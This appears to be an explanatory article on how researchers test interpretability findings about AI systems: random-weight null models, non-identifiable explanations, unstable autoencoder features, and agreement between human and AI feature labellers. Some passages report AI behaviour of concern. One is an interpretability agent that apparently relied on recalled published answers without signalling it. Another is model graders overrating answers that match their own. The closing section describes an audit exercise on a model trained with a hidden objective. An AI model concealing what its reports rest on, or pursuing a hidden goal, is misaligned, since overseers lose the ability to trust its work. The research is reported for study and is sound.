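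A shared influence weakens the evidence from investigators' agreement only if it could have produced the answer they agreed on. Two chemists who learned from the same textbook can still give independent evidence about whether a liquid is acidic, unless the textbook was wrong about acids. Shared training is a more serious worry when the conclusion depends on interpretation, as it did for the group-selection modellers. The worry also applies to AI systems, since several language models may have been trained on much the same text.

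If one of the answers raises a concern, the best remedy is usually to add an investigator who differs in that respect. If a study relies on a doubtful survey, one new survey would help more than fifty more analyses of the old one. If the concern is training, someone from another field could list the assumptions that the investigators never thought to mention, as Wade did for the twelve models.

An organiser can also test a group's independence directly by planting a known error in a practice dataset, such as a column of incomes recorded in the wrong currency, and seeing who notices. If nine out of ten analysts miss it, their agreement about the real data is poor evidence that the data contain no similar error.

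## Testing a description of an AI system's internals

Researchers who study AI systems can go further than planting an error in a dataset by building a whole system that has learned nothing. They can then analyse it in the usual way to see whether their method still produces apparent findings, as several popular methods do.

### What investigators look for

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer calculates new numbers from the previous layer's, using weights that start out random and are gradually adjusted by training. The numbers the layers produce for a particular input are called activations. Investigators can record every activation exactly and repeat any run, which an anthropologist studying a village can't do, but working out what the activations mean is hard.

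A single neuron, the unit that produces one number, often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks produce their outputs, therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that can spread across many neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a feature in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A feature for the colour blue should be active when the text concerns something blue, and strengthening or suppressing it should change what the network writes about blue things.

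Three methods are especially common:

- A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from the activations, such as whether a film review is positive.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features at a time, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or even millions. Nobody tells it which features to find.
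- Circuit discovery is a search for a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce some behaviour by itself. The researcher then tries to work out what each piece of the circuit does.

Each method makes different assumptions. Most probes, and sparse autoencoders generally, assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If a layer had just two neurons, its activations could be plotted as a point on graph paper, and "blue" might mean further towards the top right. Sparse autoencoders also assume that the activations are sums of such directions, with only a few in use at once. Circuit discovery assumes that a small part of the network produces the behavior being studied, and that this part follows an algorithm simple enough for people to understand.

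These assumptions can be wrong. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts take curved or more complicated forms, and regard directions as an approximation that works in some settings. A method can also impose its assumption on the result. One popular kind of sparse autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of features for each input, say the 64 strongest, so its descriptions will be sparse whether or not the network works that way.

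The network may also use a method that nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned clock-face arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. People might solve such problems by carrying, but the network used a method based on waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotional content. The analysis included many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

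The salmon was a null model, a comparison system known to lack what the investigators are looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using networks with random weights in the same way. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery produced plausible explanations of such networks.

Suppose a probe uses a trained network's activations to judge whether a review is positive, and is right 85% of the time. Half the reviews are positive, so guessing would score 50%. A probe on the same kind of network with random weights scores 70%. Random weights scramble a review without erasing the differences between its words, so a probe can still learn that certain words tend to appear in good reviews. Training the network therefore accounts for only 15 of the 35 points above chance.

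A single random network might be unusual, so researchers should use many. To calculate a p-value, they count how many random networks score at least as well as the trained one, add one, and divide by the number of random networks plus one. If none of 20 random networks reaches 85%, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If 7 out of 100 reach it, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.079, and the 15 points are less convincing.

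Comparing a trained network with randomised copies of it can overturn results that seem strong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this comparison for BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 randomised copies. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, probes on the trained network did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

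BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The probes used an average over all the words in a sentence, which could hide what training added, and BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in later layers. But above-chance accuracy on BERT was not evidence of learning, because probes on the random copies also scored above chance.

Researchers also have to choose what to randomise. In a third experiment, researchers used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They kept the network's learned representations of individual words and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. By the end of the network, probes did clearly better on the trained layers than on the random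 ones, so the trained layers added some geographical information, but much of it was already in the word representations.

In the film-review example, a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels would score about 50%. Comparing the original probe with this one would show only that the activations have some connection with sentiment. The random network is the better comparison for a claim about what the AI system's training achieved.

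### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four types of failure, which could all affect the film-review probe:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the settings or luck. The probe might score 85% on these reviews and 76% on the next batch.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If the network represents sentiment as a curve, a probe that looks for a direction may miss most of it.
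- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Two probes might both score 85% by reading different patterns, so the score cannot show which pattern the network relies on.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the probe shows that a researcher can read sentiment from the activations, but the researcher reports that the network uses sentiment to produce its output.

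Ordinary statistical care addresses estimation error, which was the problem in the salmon study. Comparing a trained network with random ones exposes many mismatches, such as crediting training with all 35 points. Neither method solves non-identifiability. A trained network could easily pass the random-network test and still have many incompatible explanations.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

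Researchers cannot list every possible explanation of a large language model, but they can for a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute simple logical functions, such as "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to calculate the exclusive or of x and y. One is to calculate "x or y" and "x and y", then return 1 if only the first is true. Another is to calculate "x without y" and "y without x", then return 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the same final answer, but their intermediate values can differ. When x and y are both 1, the intermediate values are both 1 in the first method and both 0 in the second. It should therefore be possible to tell which method a network uses by looking inside it.

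Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, deleting the rest of the network each time. They found 85 circuits that computed the network's function perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label its neurons as logical steps, or about 45,500 interpretations in all.

Researchers can label the same neuron in several ways because its activation can take many values, while a logical value is either 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when its inputs x and y are both 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. A researcher who counts anything above 0.3 as a 1 will conclude that the neuron computes "x or y". One who uses a cut-off of 0.7 will conclude that it computes "x and y". The activations fit both labels, and the researcher's choice of coarse-graining determines which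 one they reach.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each match by changing an intermediate step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that the outputs still agreed. 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

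When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 among networks that had any. No network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not always narrow them to one, because several could be equally simple.

The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ, because the choices multiply. Six neurons with three acceptable labels each would give 729 combinations, many of which differ by only one label. But the network also supported two different algorithms, so some explanations do conflict about how it works.

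The implications for large models are less clear. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, although the decline levelled off after four functions. Language models learn far more than four functions, but they are also vastly bigger. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They accept that their networks are toys, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

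### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

One reason an investigator can face several good explanations is that there is too little evidence to choose between them. Many curves pass through the same three points, and a fourth point may rule most of them out. Probes and sparse autoencoders often have this problem, because many readings fit the recorded activations. More varied data or a stricter limit on which explanations to consider can help.

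The other reason is that the network contains more than one mechanism for the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives a 0 or a 1, copies it to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Circuits containing only A, only B, or both all reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

Watching this network in ordinary use can't show whether A or B produces the output, because both do. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, since A and B are equally simple. Removing parts one at a time is misleading. If a researcher removes only A or only B, the other still carries the input and the output stays the same, so the researcher could easily conclude that neither unit matters. Similarly, when a researcher disables an important part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensate.

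### Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

Sparse autoencoders offer a practical way to check identifiability in large models. If the activations contain one natural set of features, two autoencoders trained from different random initial weights should both find it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features between the two autoencoders and measured the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if this similarity was at least 0.7 both for the direction that detects the feature and for the direction that writes it back. By this standard, two autoencoders shared 42% of their features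 for a small Pythia model and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B.

Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were hard to explain, but some had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test scored that explanation 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest match in a second autoencoder responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. A researcher with only the first autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

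In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three runs on a very small Pythia model. When the autoencoders could use 64 features per input, 64% of features appeared in all three runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 features per input and to 3% with 256. With 256, most features were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

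| Study | Network | Features in each autoencoder | What counts as stable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Found in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | Found in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | about 16,000 | Found in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | about 8,000 | Found in both of two other runs | 64% |

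The later studies used smaller dictionaries, which tend to be more stable, and compared only the direction that writes a feature back, so the rising figures do not show that the method is improving. The results suggest that a claim about one feature from one autoencoder needs further support, especially if the dictionary is large.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. But the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of the activations, so they are not simply noise. Two surveyors who map the same field with grids laid at different angles will record different coordinates, and the autoencoders may be doing something similar.

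To test this idea, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2. Where a shared plane is the cause, it is better to describe the whole region than to name each direction in it.

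Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the dead salmon test on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, but automatically written explanations of the features could still score well, so measuring stability revealed a problem that the explanation scores did not.

Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked within a single run for signs that a feature was stable, meaning that other runs would find it too. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than features with directions far from all the others, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Using six such measurements, they could rank a random stable feature above a random unstable one about 87% of the time.

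Even a perfectly stable feature could be an artefact, because all the runs share the same assumptions and could therefore make the same error. On GPT-2, about 81% of the features from an older autoencoder design were stable, compared with 52% for the newer design at a similar level of sparsity, but the older design reconstructed the activations less accurately. Choosing a method for its stability alone might therefore produce a more repeatable but less faithful description. Checking whether a feature appears in autoencoders of different designs is a better test than checking whether it recurs across runs of the same design.

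### Interventions that separate rival explanations

Investigators can change any activation in an AI system and observe the effect. In the network with units A and B, a researcher can force A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1. If only B mattered, it would output 0, so that explanation fails. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves the correct one.

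Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether the feature affects anything else. Unit A would fail the removal check and pass the activation check. That combination suggests a second mechanism, which the researcher can then look for.

Interventions do not always narrow the possible explanations to one. All 159 matches in the tiny network had passed a test based on interventions. In the example with A and B, the researcher knew which two units to force, but in a large model, different backup mechanisms may operate in different contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

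Forcing an activation can also put the network in a state it would never reach on its own. A and B always match in ordinary use, so forcing A alone shows how the network is wired but not how it normally runs. In a large model, such a change could activate a pathway that is usually dormant, and the researcher might mistake it for the normal mechanism. Copying an activation from a run on another real input reduces this risk because that value occurs naturally, but it may still not occur naturally in combination with the network's other activations.

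### Comparing two networks without explaining either

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks solve a task in the same way, without first working out how either one solves it. If a small model and a large one use the same method, researchers could study the small one and apply the explanation to both.

To test whether two networks use the same method, researchers first make variants of each by altering parts that seem irrelevant to the task, so each variant should still use the original method. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The variant should be closer nearly always if the two networks use different methods, and about half the time if they use the same one.

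The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times the network's own variant is closer. Each round includes one comparison for each of the two networks, so ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is then 0 if the variant is closer in all 20, 0.6 if it is closer in 14, and 1 if it is closer in 10.

To check the test against known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each program into 100 different networks. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted the numbers. Pairs of networks built from the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged only 0.01. The scores therefore reflected both the exact program and whether it sorted or counted.

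Sun and Toneva then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were more similar to particular GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a reason.

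The result for the hand-written programs is the stronger evidence, because the researchers knew the right answers and the networks varied in design. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and architecture as well as circuits, and any of these differences could lower the score between families. A better test would compare two models from the same family that researchers trained to solve the task in different ways.

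The test also depends on knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant. Someone who removed A from the two-unit network and saw no change might wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant. We also could not tell from a perfect score what method the two models share, and it could be an unreliable shortcut.

### Judging an explanation by its use

If several explanations pass every test, investigators may not need to choose between them. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view, that an explanation need not be unique if it is useful for prediction and control. Similarly, physicists use two standard formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe motion in different terms and make the same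 predictions.

On this view, the purpose determines which evidence matters. If a company wants to use the film-review probe to sort reviews, the 70% score on a random network is mostly irrelevant, and the company should compare the probe's 85% with the score of a cheaper program that just reads the text. A researcher who claims that the network learned about sentiment in training needs the 15-point gap as evidence, and would need an intervention to show that the network relies on sentiment.

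*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should state which questions an explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will allow, and how they will measure error. Once they have made those choices, the best explanation is a matter of fact, although several may tie. In that case, they should report all of them, or at least say that others exist. Researchers should also test claims of usefulness against a null model, because an explanation may appear to help with a task that would have gone just as well without it.

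Realists can accept all of this and still want to know the true mechanism, which requires evidence that singles it out. The two-unit network has two working pathways whether or not anyone needs to know about both.

The pragmatic view works less well when people can't say in advance what they will need an explanation for. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every ordinary output of the two-unit network, so it is good enough for forecasting. But if the output is harmful and a developer disables A to prevent it, the output won't change. A developer who may need to switch a behaviour off should therefore test the explanation by trying to switch the behaviour off, preferably before an emergency.

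## Comparing human and AI interpreters of AI internals

Language models now write most explanations of features, because people can't read enough examples. At a minute per feature, one person would need about 270 hours to review a modest dictionary of 16,384 features. Researchers therefore check only a sample by hand. Both people and models can bring preconceptions to this work, and they can also pick up preconceptions from each other.

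### How a feature gets its label

Barez and colleagues describe the usual workflow, in which a sparse autoencoder first extracts the features. A language model, the labeller, then reads passages that strongly activate one feature and writes a short label, such as "Python code for reading and writing files". A second model, the scorer, receives only this label and some new passages, and predicts how active the feature will be in each. Researchers accept the label if the predictions match the recorded activity; otherwise, the labeller writes another.

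People then check a sample. Barez and colleagues suggest 5% as an example, which would be about 820 features out of 16,384. They recommend not telling the checkers which labels were picked at random, which were flagged by an automatic test and which have already passed other tests. Someone who knows a label is suspect will probably look harder for faults in it.

### Where preconceptions enter

The choice of examples can change how an interpreter describes a feature. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the passages that activate a feature most strongly are often very similar, so the labeller describes their shared wording and misses the feature's wider function. To address this, the paper adds randomly chosen activating passages and lets the labeller answer "Uninterpretable". Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in image models in *A Distributional View for Visual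 Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that slightly moving the cut-off for a "strong" example can replace many of the images and make a feature seem to mean something else.

A stored collection of examples can also omit the most informative ones. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at a feature with 45 stored examples, most of which suggested that it responded to the English word "the". When they tried every word in the model's vocabulary, the feature also responded to Italian words such as "nella" and "nei", which mean "in the". None of the words they found this way appeared in the stored examples.

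An investigator who asks for a one-sentence label assumes that the feature has one meaning, usually whatever activates it. Liu and colleagues built an AI agent that separately describes what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. One feature activates on text about tourism, but strengthening it makes the model more likely to write place names such as Malibu and Puglia. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both activation and effect, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%.

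An imprecise label can score well if the test is too easy. Suppose a feature responds only to cats and the labeller writes "animals". The scorer will do very well with this label if the inactive test passages are about tax law and football, but worse if some are about dogs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds passages that don't activate the feature but do activate a similar one. It also has two models from different companies write labels and test each other's, since a model may understand its own vague wording better than anyone else would.

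### Three experts and 16,384 features

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that brings people back into this workflow. Three language models each labelled all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google. One of the three also scored the labels. The tool grouped similar phrases from each feature's three labels to show where the labels agreed.

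Three interpretability researchers then used the tool separately, for about two hours each, to give every feature one of five diagnoses:

- Well explained: the labels capture what the examples have in common.
- Missed syntax: the labels miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending.
- Missed context: the labels miss a shared topic or tone.
- Noisy activation: the examples have no clear pattern.
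- Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary.

Anyone who reads one label at a time will miss the last problem. One expert found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had a feature of its own. Each label was accurate, but the division between the two features made little sense.

The experts gave a final diagnosis by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features. For each expert, a simple classifier trained on that expert's decisions diagnosed the rest.

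Kim, Lee and colleagues compared the results with reference labels for the 233 features that at least one expert had diagnosed by hand. They used macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each diagnosis, it combines precision (the share of features given that diagnosis whose reference label matches) and recall (the share of features with that reference label that were given the diagnosis). It then averages the scores for the five diagnoses equally, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones.

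| Source of the diagnoses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic rules, no expert | 0.36 |
| One expert plus classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand diagnoses only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's diagnoses only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

A single expert scored little better than the automatic rules overall, but made different mistakes. The rules identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% as well explained, while the experts identified 67 to 87%. Someone who wants to avoid relying on meaningless features would therefore gain a lot from an expert's help.

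### Why three experts scored higher than one

Most of the rise from about 0.4 to 0.62 came from inspecting more features by hand, rather than from pooling opinions. Across the three sessions, replacing the classifiers' diagnoses with another expert's hand diagnoses added a net 158 correct answers. Voting could matter only for the 33 features that two or three experts had inspected, and it added a net nine.

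The rise is also partly explained by how the researchers chose the reference set. It contains only features that at least one expert had inspected, so the combined group had a hand diagnosis for every one of them. For the other 16,151 features, the group still depends on the classifiers, and the 0.62 does not apply. The classifiers may do better on those features than the bottom row of the table suggests, because the tool was designed to send the experts many ambiguous cases.

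Pairs of experts agreed with kappas of 0.48 to 0.66, well above chance. Going by the published totals, the three pairs had only 16, 18 and 25 hand-diagnosed features in common, so these kappas are probably imprecise. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained rather than noisy.

All three experts concluded that noisy activation was the most common failure, with totals between 7,123 and 7,613. Their agreement suggests that the autoencoder needs more attention than the labellers do. But the experts had the same tutorial and the same software, which put low-scoring features in the failure group. Its designers had set the default cut-off so that the two groups would be roughly equal. The experts could change the cut-off, but starting from the same one may have made their totals more alike. They agreed much less about the rarer failures. One expert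 ended with 70 cases of missed syntax and another with 1,187.

The reference labels are also judgments. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the study's authors first labelled the 233 features separately. The author then consulted the model's written reasons before settling each final label, without seeing the experts' answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the final labels reflect the author's interpretation rather than independent truth. A score of 0.62 therefore measures agreement with one author who had the model's help. A second author working without the model's reasons would show how much the labels depend on the first author or on those reasons.

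### Reading the machine's label first

Two of the experts studied the examples before looking at the machine's labels. The third read the labels first. For one feature labeled "missing", this expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and decided that the label needed revision. Later, the expert looked more closely, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words, and changed the diagnosis to well explained. The same happened with two more features.

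Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute the three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives. They think the label led the expert to look for something too literal. But the first judgment may have been right, and the expert, with the label still in mind, may have eventually found a way to make it fit. Showing the examples to someone who has never seen the label would help decide between these explanations.

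Three features and one expert provide little evidence, and this expert's hand diagnoses scored highest of the three, at 0.65. But the author who made the reference labels worked from the same screens, including the machine labels, so the reference labels may be biased in the same way. Looking at the examples first takes almost no effort and leaves a record of what the person thought before the machine's label could influence them.

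Machine labels can still help after an expert has studied the examples. Another expert found no pattern in one feature's examples, then took the suggestion "careful examination of records" from the labels and checked it against the examples. The expert rejected it because several didn't fit.

### What the agreement figures measure

Other studies report higher agreement than DECODE, but on different questions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, did not use labels. They showed raters five passages, four that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked which was the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The human raters, who were the authors, were right 65% of the time on average over 56 features.

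On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's success rates had a correlation of 0.87, so they tended to find the same features easy and the same ones hard. They may still have had different ideas of what each feature represents. For example, if four passages are about French wine and the fifth is about football, one rater can find the intruder by thinking "wine" and another by thinking "France".

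In the study by Liu and colleagues, two researchers rated the AI agent's accounts of 40 features without seeing the agent's scores or each other's ratings. Their kappa was 0.826 for whether an account was plausible enough to pass, and their weighted kappa was 0.841 for the full five-point ratings. Because both researchers read the same machine-written accounts, these figures show that they judge plausibility similarly, but not that either would have arrived at those accounts alone. The sample deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, which makes agreement easier than in a batch where nearly everything is good.

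The same two researchers also classified whether each feature's trigger and effect had the same meaning, related meanings or no clear connection. They disagreed on 12 of the 40 features, and kappa was only 0.576. The 70.7% figure for features whose two meanings differ depends on this kind of classification, so it is less certain than it looks.

In two further studies, the level of agreement varied with what was compared. *C²R* (2026), which presents a new way of training sparse autoencoders, had three people repeat an AI scorer's task on 30 features. Their predictions matched the AI's 97.3% of the time, but the scores calculated from those predictions correlated at only 0.74. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had two people assess an AI agent's accounts of circuits. They agreed well about the quality of the descriptions but much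 less about whether a proposed experiment would fully test the agent's hypothesis.

| Study | Question for the raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *C²R* | Given this label, will the feature be active here? | 97.3% match between people and AI |
| Paulo and Belrose | Which passage is the odd one out? | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Liu and colleagues | Is this account plausible? | Kappa of 0.83 |
| *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* | How good is this description? | Weighted kappa of 0.80 |
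| Kim, Lee and colleagues | Which of five diagnoses fits? | Kappas of 0.48 to 0.66 |
| Liu and colleagues | How are trigger and effect related? | Kappa of 0.58 |
| *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* | Does this experiment fully test the hypothesis? | Weighted kappa of 0.46 |

The rows use different measures, so they are not strictly comparable. But raters seem to agree most when they judge something specific in front of them, and least when they decide what kind of explanation or evidence is good enough. The nine evaluators who rated explanations of a face-generating network were asked for broad judgments, such as usefulness, and agreed only at chance level.

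### An AI investigator that already knew the answer

Researchers can also test an AI interpreter by asking it to repeat published work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs and runs its own experiments, and tried it on six circuits that people had already explained. A second model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published ones.

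The agent did fairly well, and several of its apparent mistakes turned out to be problems with the published answers. One concerned an attention head, a component that carries information forward from earlier text. Earlier researchers had called it a "previous-token" head, meaning that it draws on the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

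The head attends to the previous token far more often than chance would produce in a passage of any length, so the label had some basis. The earlier researchers had also studied the head on one narrow task, where it may behave more regularly. But readers will expect a "previous-token head" to attend to the previous token most of the time, and this one doesn't. A scoring system that treats the published name as correct would penalise an agent for noticing this.

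The agent's successes were also suspect, because it may have recalled published findings. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about John, Mary and the drink, it listed specific heads and their published roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. During the experiments, Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, had mostly avoided the published terms, and had given imperfect answers, so nothing in its reports would have alerted a reader that it might be relying on recall.

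For other circuits, Claude could make a good guess from the task alone. The published answers fell into two to seven groups per circuit, so even a vague guess had a fair chance of matching. The agent could run its own experiments, but it did not consistently outscore a simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one go.

### The noise test and the swap test

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

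noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

When α is 0 the experimental results are intact, and when α is 1 they are pure noise. Claude's accuracy fell substantially once α rose above 0.7. An agent that relied on memory would have done about as well with noise as with intact results, so Claude was using the results.

Accuracy hardly changed at lower levels of noise, which is harder to interpret because either careful reading or memory of the answer could explain it. Suppose an experiment gives the name "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to a random word. With α at 0.7, "Mary" gets about 0.27 and the random word 0.63. Over ten experiments, the random word keeps changing but the correct name stays at about 0.27, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. The test also can't show whether Claude would have understood the intact results without having read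 the answer. Testing that would require a circuit that nobody had published when the model was trained.

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They swapped the weights that determine which positions each head attends to, then separately the weights that determine what information it passes on, and averaged the two changes in output to get a distance between the heads.

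They used the distances to judge how an interpreter had grouped the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75, and swapping those values gives −0.75. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21.

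The experts did better than chance, but their groups were not very distinct either. The swap test checks only whether heads belong together, so an interpreter could group them perfectly and give every group the wrong name. The test may also miss some real similarities, because two heads in different layers could do the same job on differently encoded information, and swapping them would then disrupt the model.

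### AI interpreters that make the same mistakes

Using several AI interpreters guards against one model's quirks, but not against mistakes the models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make the same ones.

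Kim, Garg and colleagues also used models to grade one another's answers. The grading model scored weaker models too high because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

Later studies have used the effective-number formula to calculate how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Using different models therefore helps, but they still share many errors.

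A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the correct answer.

These studies tested exam questions and ratings, not feature labels, so the exact figures may not carry over. If they did, the three labellers in DECODE would be equivalent to about two independent ones. An advantage of labelling is that researchers can compare a scorer's predictions with the feature's recorded activity, so two models that share a misconception about the feature will predict badly and score poorly. But a label can still score well and mislead people if both models read it in a way that people don't, for example by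 taking "formal language" to mean legal contracts.

### Planting the answer

Recorded activity can't settle larger questions, such as whether a model has a hidden goal. If three teams examine a model and all report the same goal, they may have found it, or they may all have relied on the same misleading clue. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem by training a hidden objective into a model. As Barez and colleagues describe it, separate teams then audited the model using different techniques, without knowing the objective.

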